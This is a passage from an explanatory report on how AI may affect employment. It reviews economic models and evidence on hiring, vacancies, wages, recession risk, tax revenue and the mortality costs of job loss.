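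Reorganizing a firm around AI seems to matter more for jobs than whether individual workers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms cut jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common among firms that used AI in many functions and invested in changing their operations. After accounting for those differences, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts. This doesn't prove that reorganizing caused the cuts, since a firm that already planned to shrink might reorganize around AI to do so.

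An earlier Census survey found a similar gap between tasks and jobs. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that about 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some workers' tasks, while only about 5% said it had changed their employment.

### New tasks and the demand for the product

Even when firms reorganize and need fewer hours for the same work, total employment may not fall. Economists often analyze this with a task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. In the model, production requires a range of tasks, and people do some of them while machines do the others. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which has two opposing effects on the demand for workers.

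The displacement effect is the loss of work to machines, which reduces labor's share of the value produced. In the productivity effect, lower costs let firms sell more, which increases demand for workers in the remaining tasks. People may also take on new tasks in which they have an advantage over machines, such as supervising AI systems. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both labor's share and the demand for workers.

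Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value a year and pays $80 million of it in wages. Automation then reduces labor's share from 80% to 70%. Total pay stays at $80 million only if the value produced rises to about $114 million. If AI does the work only slightly more cheaply than people did, costs barely fall, and the industry is unlikely to grow that much. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than very good automation, at least while people still have other tasks to do.

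In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks can offset the work lost to automation, but enough of them won't necessarily appear. They attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their article to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

For a single occupation, much depends on how customers respond to lower prices. The elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI reduces the labor needed for each unit of a product by a fraction s, and the price falls by the same fraction. Sales then grow by a factor of (1 − s)⁻ᵉ, while each sale needs only 1 − s as much labor as before. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

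(1 − s)¹⁻ᵉ

If bookkeepers need 15% less time for each client, s is 0.15. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 8%, because the new clients don't bring in enough work to replace the hours saved. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of 1 and rises by about 18% at an elasticity of 2.

The formula assumes that the AI costs nothing and that customers get the whole saving. It also assumes that wages stay the same, that new clients need as much work as old ones, and that the elasticity doesn't change as prices fall. The table shows what happens if half of the saving goes to the AI's supplier or to the firm's profits, so that the price falls by only 7.5%.

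| Elasticity of demand | Employment if the price falls 15% | Employment if the price falls 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8% | −12% |
| 1 | No change | −8% |
| 2 | +18% | −1% |

Even when customers are very responsive to price, the gain in jobs disappears if they receive only half the saving. AI is not free in practice, though it can be cheap next to a salary. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

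Demand is also unlikely to stay elastic forever. Once a small firm's accounts are in order, it has no use for a second set. This may already be happening to some extent in software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. But the new apps may simply be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

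### How the gap could close quickly

Job losses lag behind high test scores because people still have to check AI's work, link its tasks together and decide how to use it. If AI takes over those activities too, job losses could follow high test scores much faster than past adoption suggests.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps that a firm assigns to people or to AI. Neighboring steps can go to AI as a single block, so the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. Consistent with this model, AI in their data tends to do runs of adjacent steps, and it does less in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered.

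The time it takes to check the work helps explain why longer chains of steps can suddenly become worthwhile. Take the 20-step process again, and suppose each check takes a person ten minutes. The person can check every step before the AI continues and have it redo any step that fails, or check only the final result and have the AI start over if it is wrong.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Time to check every step | Time to check only the result |
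|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 235 minutes | 258 minutes |
| 90% | 12% | 222 minutes | 82 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 211 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 202 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the AI gets 85% of steps right, checking only the result takes longer than checking every step. At 95%, it takes less than a seventh of the time, even though the AI still fails on most attempts. A 36% success rate therefore doesn't prevent automation when failures are easy to spot and new attempts cost little. The example assumes that the AI's time costs nothing, that repeated attempts are independent and that checking the result takes no longer than checking one step. These assumptions roughly hold for a bank reconciliation, which either balances or doesn't, but much less so for a tax return, where an error may go unnoticed until an inspector finds it two years later.

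*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* likewise predicts that better AI will bring returns only once it is good enough to make longer chains of tasks worthwhile. A test score could then rise for years with little effect on employment before a further gain of a few points has a large effect.

Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. aleximas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. A firm that automates it still needs a worker who has 19 other tasks, but if it is the only task she has left, the firm saves her whole salary and so has a much stronger reason to invest. A reader of the essay commented that workers in such jobs could become more and more valuable until their last task is automated, and then lose their jobs almost at once. Gans and Goldfarb's model also allows for sudden changes, because firms may need to automate several tasks together even when AI improves smoothly.

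When people couldn't review all the new code, the software company started to remove the bottleneck by having AI review most of it. If the same thing happened at every later stage, the ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' model would no longer apply, because it depends on human effort remaining necessary. Rising demand wouldn't protect jobs either. Once an AI agent does all of a bookkeeper's work, including the checking, the new clients attracted by a lower price create no work for bookkeepers.

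New firms could also avoid the delays that existing firms face when they reorganize. A bookkeeping service that starts out with AI agents has no existing staff to retrain and no twenty-year-old software to connect. The larger gains in newer code at the company He and colleagues studied are consistent with this advantage, although newer code also tends to use more modern technology. Such a service would still need customers to trust it and someone to accept liability for its mistakes.

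If an outside supplier could do the bookkeeping with AI, a plumbing firm could replace its bookkeeper by switching to that supplier, without adopting AI or reorganizing anything itself. The owner might then truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI.

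## What employment and hiring data show so far

By mid-2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States. But employers had advertised fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI and hired fewer young people into them. Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Some of the most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll processor ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by a language model.

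Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore fell about 19%. This relative decline was 15% as of July 2025.

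The 19% gap can widen even when young people find work, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. For example, a young woman who becomes an electrician because she can't find work as a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones. Total employment in her age group fell only about 2%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

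The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, so wage data alone would not have shown the change.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people have its model Claude do a task for them or help them do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about ten percentage points for each standard-deviation increase in such use. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI for help, especially for experienced workers. This may be because AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from years of practice, and new graduates mostly have the first kind.

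ADP's records underrepresent firms with fewer than ten workers and overrepresent exposed occupations, so they are not a fair sample of US employers. The main analysis also covers only firms that stayed in the data throughout. National surveys show a similar but weaker pattern among young workers. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, other researchers have found that US and UK employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, beginning in 2022.

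### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

A decline that began in 2022 is harder to attribute to AI, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A software firm that doubled its staff in 2021 might well have stopped hiring junior programmers in 2023 even without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the first *Canaries* results, published in August 2025, to interest rates.

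Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records since 2018. The 95% ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What the comparison accounts for | Relative change in employment (percentage points) | 95% range |
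|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. This is fairly good evidence against interest rates as the main cause, but the test depends on how accurately it measures which occupations are sensitive to them.

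Remote work is another plausible explanation for the gap, because people can do many exposed jobs from home and a firm may be reluctant to train a beginner it rarely sees. Accounting for remote work, using data by occupation from Lambert and Schindler (2026), reduces the gap by less than three points.

Accounting for education makes the biggest difference. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, so the gap could come from a weak graduate job market unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the work of new graduates, accounting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The last two ranges in the table include zero, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which interpretation is right.

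A general hiring freeze could also produce a gap like this. Many people in less exposed jobs start work at 18, while accountants typically start at 22 or later. If every firm stopped hiring, the number of accountants aged 22 to 25 would fall quickly, whereas many electricians of the same age would already have jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which counts against this explanation.

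Overhiring is harder to rule out because exposed occupations came through the pandemic better than others, so some later reversal was likely. But by November 2022 their relative position had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and it has since fallen further. The pattern also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They still describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

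Another approach is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. This avoids relying on exposure ratings, but firms choose whether to adopt, and a company's growth may lead it both to buy AI tools and to hire people. Firms that don't use AI may lose business to competitors that do, so the comparison group may be affected too.

### Studies that find little overall change

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. Its measure is

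D = ½ × Σ |share of workers now − share of workers at the start|

with the sum taken over all occupations. D is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In the first report, published in October 2025, Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet.

This measure could easily miss the change in the ADP data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in the number of young workers in those groups is therefore a loss of at most 0.6% of the whole sample. If older workers took some of those jobs, the mix of occupations would change even less.

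In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots to government records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no significant effect of the chatbots on either, and its estimates rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. This evidence is strong for people who already had jobs but weaker for people firms might otherwise have hired, and it covers only the first two years of chatbots.

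Exposure ratings ignore actual use, so Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, built a measure of observed exposure. It counts tasks that a language model could do and that people use Claude for at work, with more weight on automated use. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but tentative signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people. The measure reflects use by one AI company's customers, who may not be typical.

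Studies of individual firms help explain how AI can replace some work without much change in total employment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examined business spending and found that the firms most exposed to AI spent about three cents on AI for each dollar of labor spending they replaced. Firms that spent a larger share of their budget on online labor marketplaces were more likely to make this substitution. The paper cautions that total demand for workers could still rise, for example if businesses need more people to install and maintain AI systems.

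*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms needed fewer workers in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more overall, so the net effect on employment was modest. Occupations did better when their exposure was limited to a few tasks, because workers could shift their time to the rest, as in the O-ring model. To test whether AI caused these changes, the researchers used differences in which universities firms had historically hired from. These differences affect firms' access to AI talent but should not otherwise affect their demand for workers.

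Regional data suggest a slow decline in employment in occupations vulnerable to AI. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) finds that, after five years, employment in these occupations was 3.6% lower in regions where employers ask for many AI skills than in regions where they ask for few. The two groups of regions also differ in many other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

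### Why vacancies, employment and unemployment can disagree

Vacancies are the jobs that employers advertise, and they change first. A firm can stop advertising in a day, while its workforce shrinks only as people leave. Suppose that a share s of an occupation's workers leave each year and that firms normally hire just enough people to replace them. If firms permanently cut hiring by 10%, employment after t years is lower by

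10% × [1 − (1 − s)ᵗ]

| Years after hiring falls 10% | Employment if 15% leave each year | Employment if 40% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5% | −4.0% |
| 3 | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 5 | −5.6% | −9.2% |

The second case is closer to that of workers aged 22 to 25, since about a quarter of them age out of the group each year. The same cut in hiring therefore reduces employment sooner among young workers, even if firms treat every age equally. Vacancies fall by 10% at the start and then stay level, while employment keeps falling for years.

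Employment can also stay steady when hiring falls, if fewer people leave. In the ADP records, both hiring and departures have declined since 2022 at every age. A firm that normally replaces ten leavers may advertise only six jobs because only six people left, and its workforce stays the same size.

Unemployment figures count only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university usually isn't looking for work. Statistics that classify unemployed people by their last occupation also miss graduates who have never had a job. So an occupation can become much harder to enter without its unemployment rate rising.

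Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advertisement may represent several jobs or none. AI makes them easier to write and post. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling, which would hide part of a fall in hiring.

### Vacancies as AI does longer tasks

*How Is Labor Demand Changing as AI Improves?* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares job vacancies with a measure of what AI can do. It bears most directly on whether AI capability predicts job losses. SunStar, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the paper covers more than 700 million online job advertisements in 110 economies and over 560,000 firms.

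Vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones during 2023 and 2024. The difference averaged about 6% over the period and approached 10% toward the end. A relative fall can occur even when vacancies are rising in both groups. For example, if vacancies rise from 100 to 120 in less exposed occupations but only from 100 to 108 in highly exposed ones, the highly exposed occupations are 10% behind.

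The measure of AI capability is how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. The gap in vacancies grew until AI could do tasks of about an hour, then stayed roughly the same as AI improved further.

The IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific shows the same pattern in more detail, using 40 million job advertisements from 19 economies up to April 2026. The Indian Express's *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles* describes three stages. When ChatGPT appeared, AI could handle tasks that take a person seconds, such as simple arithmetic, and vacancies barely changed. By the time AI could handle tasks that take about an hour, such as finding and fixing bugs in a small code library, vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen by nearly 10% relative to others. AI can now do some tasks that take a day, such as training a machine learning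 model, and the gap has not widened.

The IMF reached these figures by comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same economy, industry and month, and by accounting for the possibility of remote work. This removes much of the influence of interest rates and overhiring. For example, higher interest rates that reduce hiring across a country's banks affect both groups. Some influence remains, because a bank that needs to save money may stop hiring programmers before it stops hiring branch staff. Vacancies in the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release, which makes the comparison more credible.

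In *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean analysis of the outlook, Lee (2026) explains that the exposure ratings measure how far AI can imitate the abilities an occupation requires. The ratings come from a 2023 study, so they can be used to compare occupations but not to track how exposure has grown since. Lee also notes that only about 5% of workers change occupation in a year, and that there is no visible movement toward less exposed work.

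Vacancies fell more where AI is more likely to replace people than to assist them. In the working paper, they fell by about 9.5% in exposed occupations where AI has little scope to complement workers and by about 4.7% where it has more. Declines were largest in rich economies, smaller in emerging economies and not statistically significant in low-income ones. Divya Kirti, an IMF economist, said the research had found no clear effect on wages, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI衝擊亞洲就業市場 IMF：相關職缺需求降1成* from 聯合新聞網.

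### Whether the fall has really stopped

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank study by Liu, Wang and Yu, found that vacancies fell in US occupations that AI could more easily replace, relative to occupations that were similarly exposed but harder to replace. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarizes research, the study used 285 million job advertisements from early 2018 to mid-2025. The relative decline grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% by the third. It averaged 12% overall, 20% for jobs that require little experience and 40% in administrative support.

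The two results may be compatible. The World Bank's data end in mid-2025, and the IMF's Asian data still show vacancies weakening during 2024 and 2025, so the US decline could have leveled off later. The World Bank study also concentrates on jobs where AI replaces people, and the IMF found a decline twice as large in such jobs. But the leveling off could also be specific to the IMF's method or to the countries it covers. It will remain uncertain until someone runs both comparisons on the same job advertisements to 2026.

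The timing of the decline is also uncertain. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that vacancies in the region's exposed jobs fell immediately and substantially after ChatGPT's release, especially in jobs where AI complements workers least. IMF data covering more of Asia show little change until mid-2023. Few firms had built ChatGPT into their work when it was released, so an immediate fall is hard to attribute to it unless employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

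### What this says about capability as a predictor

The IMF findings offer some support for using AI capability to predict where hiring will weaken. Occupations that rely on abilities AI can imitate lost vacancies relative to others, and the losses were larger where AI can replace people than where it assists them.

AI capability was a much worse predictor of how far hiring would fall. The longest task AI could do grew from about an hour to about a day without any further decline in the IMF data. Extending the earlier trend would have led to a forecast of a much larger fall by April 2026.

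A threshold at one-hour tasks would also have come too late for early warning, because vacancies had already fallen nearly 10% by the time AI reached that level. A threshold at tasks of a few minutes might have given some notice. But nobody could have known in 2022 which level to choose, and a level chosen now to fit the past may not work for the next decline.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that ordering the months by AI capability is nearly the same as ordering them by date, because AI has become more capable almost every month since 2022. Anything else that weakened hiring in 2023 and 2024 and then stopped would produce the same curve. If firms were correcting earlier overhiring, for example, vacancies would have fallen and then leveled off once they finished, regardless of what AI could do by then.

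Even if AI did cause the fall, the plateau has several possible explanations. Only about 6% of firms in Asia ask for AI skills in job advertisements, so most may not have reorganized enough to use AI's newer abilities. Firms that do ask for these skills are increasing their vacancies faster than other firms, even in exposed occupations, which offsets some of the decline. Finally, the examples of hour-long and day-long tasks come from programming, so they may not show whether AI can handle a bookkeeper's invoices and calls from the tax office.

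If slow adoption explains the plateau, vacancies could start falling again as more firms catch up, even without new advances in AI. If new demand for people with AI skills explains it, the plateau could last until AI can do that work too. The IMF expects the effect on employment to build up gradually, because job advertisements cover only new hiring.

A better test would measure AI capability separately for each occupation and repeat the measurement as models improve. Researchers could then check whether vacancies fell most in the occupations where AI had recently improved most, which would separate the effect of capability from other changes over the same period. GDPval's scores could be a starting point, but 44 occupations is a small sample, and with 30 tasks in each, a gain of a few points could easily be noise.

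## How job losses could become an economic catastrophe

Job losses in a few occupations become an economic catastrophe only if they also harm people who still have work. They could do this by pushing down wages, causing a recession, or leaving governments unable to pay for support.

### Why wages could fall for everyone

A bookkeeper who loses her job looks for other work, which puts some downward pressure on pay in every job she could do. If AI displaces people from many occupations at once, wages could fall even for workers whose own tasks AI can't do.

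*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models when this would happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, production consists of many small tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, which rises as AI improves, and only people can do the rest.

Automation initially makes workers more valuable, because cheap machine work increases what the remaining human tasks are worth. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. When machines can do a large enough share, some people have to work on the same tasks as machines, and all workers then earn only what a machine earns for the same work. This happens when the automated share reaches

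K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labor. Korinek and Suh start with K at 4.6, L at 1 and 61% of tasks automated, so without new investment the turning point comes at 82%. Below that point, their other assumptions give a wage of

w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

where Φ is the automated share and A, the economy's general productivity, is 0.5. Past the turning point, the wage is simply A. The table uses this formula to compare an economy that hasn't added any capital with one that has doubled it, with the starting wage set at 100.

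| Share of tasks automated | Wage with the original capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |

At 80% automation, wages have fallen by more than half if there has been no new investment, but risen by about a fifth if capital has doubled. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

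One simulation compared four scenarios for automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages and output both grow at about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but can never do some of the others. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

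The weakest assumption in this pathway is the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep growing in the long run unless machines take over more than about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, provided that some tasks always remain. That is very fast, but the threshold is so high only because people in the model end up saving about 56% of output, far more than rich countries save today. With less investment, slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse. Korinek and Suh also assume that firms use AI for a task as soon as it is worthwhile, without the delays in adoption and reorganization that have slowed real firms.

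Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources earn a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slow-automation scenario. Society could protect wages by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

In this model, output grows by 18% a year after full automation, even if wages collapse. The model's single representative household gets richer because it owns all the capital. A wage collapse would be a catastrophe for people who own little and live on their wages.

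### Why total wages might hold up

Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. The value of the computing power needed to replace a worker then limits her pay. If replacing a bookkeeper takes computing power that could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere, her pay can't stay above $40,000, however large the economy becomes.

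As computing power grows, the labor share therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all of today's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the low end of that range, ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain, computing power would have to grow about ten million times before the labor share was certain to fall to 1%. The share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do a person's job.

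But Restrepo finds that total wages never drop below their level before AGI. He argues that some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving would increase total output, so in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

This argument requires labor and computing power to be the only scarce resources. A real bookkeeping firm in the zone would also need an office and electricity, and might have to outbid a data center for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from wages and such resources would still rise, though that would not help a worker who owns no land.

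The comparison with today's wages is also less comforting than it sounds, because Restrepo's economy before AGI uses only labor, while workers today already use a great deal of machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after a collapse equal what people would earn with no machines, so wages can fall about 64% from where they started without dropping below that level.

Individual workers can lose a lot even if total wages do not fall. If computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly, but if AI methods are the limit, firms adopt each advance immediately and pay can drop suddenly. In that case, workers take a pay cut when their last remaining task becomes automatable, because they have no other task to move to.

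### From lost pay to a recession

Neither model can produce a recession, because both assume that everyone has work and that the economy uses everything it produces. In practice, people who lose their pay spend less, which can cause other people to lose their jobs.

Suppose AI replaces workers who earned $100 billion a year and spent 90% of it. The money goes instead to business owners, who spend 40% of it. Spending falls by $50 billion, so shops and restaurants lose sales and cut staff, who then spend less too. If each dollar of income lost this way reduces spending by another 50 cents, the total drop in spending reaches $100 billion.

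Credit can make the recession worse. A bookkeeper who can't find comparable work may run through her savings and stop paying her mortgage. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans for every $10 of its own money, and defaults cost it $2. It now has $8 of its own money and $98 of loans. To get back to its original ratio without raising new money, it has to cut its loans by $18, to $80. Some of the businesses that can't borrow will then lay people off.

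Lenders usually expect borrowers who lose their jobs in a recession to find similar work when it ends. If AI has permanently shrunk an occupation, that expectation is wrong, and loans that looked safe because the borrower had a steady office job may be risky.

The least certain step is the initial fall in spending. If owners invest their extra profits in new buildings and equipment, or if customers spend what they save from lower prices, total spending may not fall at all. Central banks can also support spending by cutting interest rates, and governments can replace part of the lost pay. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal for US economic policy, cites research that longer unemployment benefits in the 2008 recession and the pandemic helped families maintain essential spending, with little effect on whether they looked for work. It also cites evidence that people's spending drops sharply when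 their benefits run out. Governments with large deficits or high inflation may be less able to extend them.

An AI recession is therefore possible but still conjecture, and the employment data through mid-2026 show no sign of one.

### Taxes on work and the cost of support

Governments might struggle to pay for support because they rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI able to do nearly all valuable work could gradually erode the two main things governments tax, labor income and human consumption, just when redistribution is most needed.

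Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60. The government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects $24. If workers' income falls to $40 and total output doesn't change, the government collects only $21. If support for displaced workers costs another $4, a balanced budget becomes a deficit of $7.

Growth can make up the difference. In this example, output would have to rise by about a third to pay for the extra support at the same tax rates. If AI doubled output and the labor share fell to 20%, revenue would rise to $36, which is $8 more than the support would cost. The strain on public finances is therefore worst when AI replaces many workers but produces little growth. In an economy growing at 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the government could afford much more support without raising tax rates.

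The pathway also depends on governments leaving their tax systems as they are. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood write that the main tax burden will have to move away from labor. This is feasible in principle but could be harder if people who lose economic importance also lose political influence. Long (2026) rejects the premise in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, written for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. She says the concern about the tax base is likely overstated and advises governments against changing what they tax in anticipation of a decline in labor income.

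Anthropic has an interest in how governments tax AI, and several of these researchers have links to the company. Restrepo has been on its Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, and *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on the same council. Anthropic had no input into Korinek and Lockwood's paper.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Most of the dangers that developers already test for could kill many people. Job loss can also shorten lives, as Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found in *Job Displacement and Mortality*.

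They matched the earnings records of a 5% sample of Pennsylvania workers to nationwide death records up to 2006. They studied men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 workers. They counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's employment the following year was at least 30% below its peak.

From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 who were not displaced. After accounting for age and earlier earnings, Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that the risk of death rose by 50–100% in the years immediately after displacement. Twenty years later it was still 10–15% higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men displaced close to retirement age were little affected.

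One objection is that firms may have laid off their least healthy workers. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, counting both the workers who stayed and those who left, and the results were consistent with their main estimates. They also excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, since such a death could look like a job loss in the data.

Lost income seems to explain much of the long-term increase in deaths. Displaced men's earnings were roughly 40% lower in the first year and still about 15% lower after 11 years. Based on how earnings and mortality are related in the data, lower average pay could account for 50–75% of the increase, and less stable pay for another 20–25%.

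These were long-serving men, many of them in the steel industry, who lost their jobs during a severe regional recession, so the average displaced worker may face less danger. Studies in Europe, where health insurance is often universal and job loss usually costs workers less, have had mixed results. Swedish men had higher mortality for up to four years after their workplaces closed, but a Finnish study found no increase. Overall death rates also tend to fall in recessions, perhaps because the average worker gets more free time without losing much lifetime income.

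By a rough calculation, if a million workers with a normal annual death rate of 3.7 per 1,000 lost their jobs, a 50–100% increase in that rate would mean about 1,800 to 3,700 additional deaths a year at first, and a 10–15% increase would mean about 370 to 550 a year later on. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths, so even this amount of displacement could reach it. But a deep recession could too, and people don't generally treat recessions like biological attacks, so the number of deaths alone doesn't settle whether mass displacement belongs with the dangers in safety frameworks.

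### Regions hit by Chinese imports

Research on US regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports offers evidence about how job losses affect whole communities. In October 2000, the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the threat of sudden large tariff increases. Imports grew quickly, and some counties faced much more competition than others because of what they manufactured.

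Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found that fatal drug overdoses rose more in the more exposed counties than in the less exposed ones, specifically among white people. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added 2 to 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. An earlier version of the paper (Pierce and Schott, 2016) also found higher suicide rates but fewer fatal heart attacks in the more exposed counties.

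In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay for Equitable Growth, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) describe two decades of upheaval. They write that workers and communities adjusted much more slowly than economists had expected. Low-wage workers earned less, and more children grew up in poor, single-parent households. *When Work Disappears*, an earlier paper by the same economists, found that more men died from drug and alcohol poisoning, HIV/AIDS and homicide.

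The cause of the job losses doesn't seem to matter much, which makes the evidence more relevant to AI. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarizes research in which manufacturing job losses unrelated to trade had very similar effects on local labor markets to those caused by trade. *The Transformation of Manufacturing and the Decline in US Employment* describes how the harm can compound, since employers may avoid an area where many applicants fail drug tests.

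The study measures how exposed counties fared relative to others, so its estimate can't be used to calculate the effect on the whole country. Scaled to 340 million Americans, 2 to 3 more overdose deaths per 100,000 would be about 7,000 to 10,000 a year. The actual national total would be smaller if, for example, the less exposed counties gained from cheaper imports.

General automation could be worse than the trade shock. A furniture worker in North Carolina could move to a growing city or train for an office job, and taxes from richer regions helped pay for disability benefits. If AI reduced the demand for labor almost everywhere, workers would have fewer places to move and fewer occupations to enter. A shock that arrived in three years instead of ten would also leave less time to adjust.

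There are also reasons to expect less harm from AI. Exposed office workers are spread across many cities, so AI may not wipe out a town's main employer. Many have more savings than factory workers had. The trade shock also coincided with a growing supply of opioids, which probably made its effects deadlier. And if AI greatly increased output, there would be more money to compensate people who lost out. The research on Chinese imports is good evidence that lasting job losses can kill people and damage communities, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many people AI would harm.

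### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected much smaller effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect over ten years by the average cost savings on that work, and got a productivity gain of less than 1% over the decade. If he is right, AI would do too little work to cause an economy-wide wage collapse, but growth would also do little to compensate the workers AI did replace.

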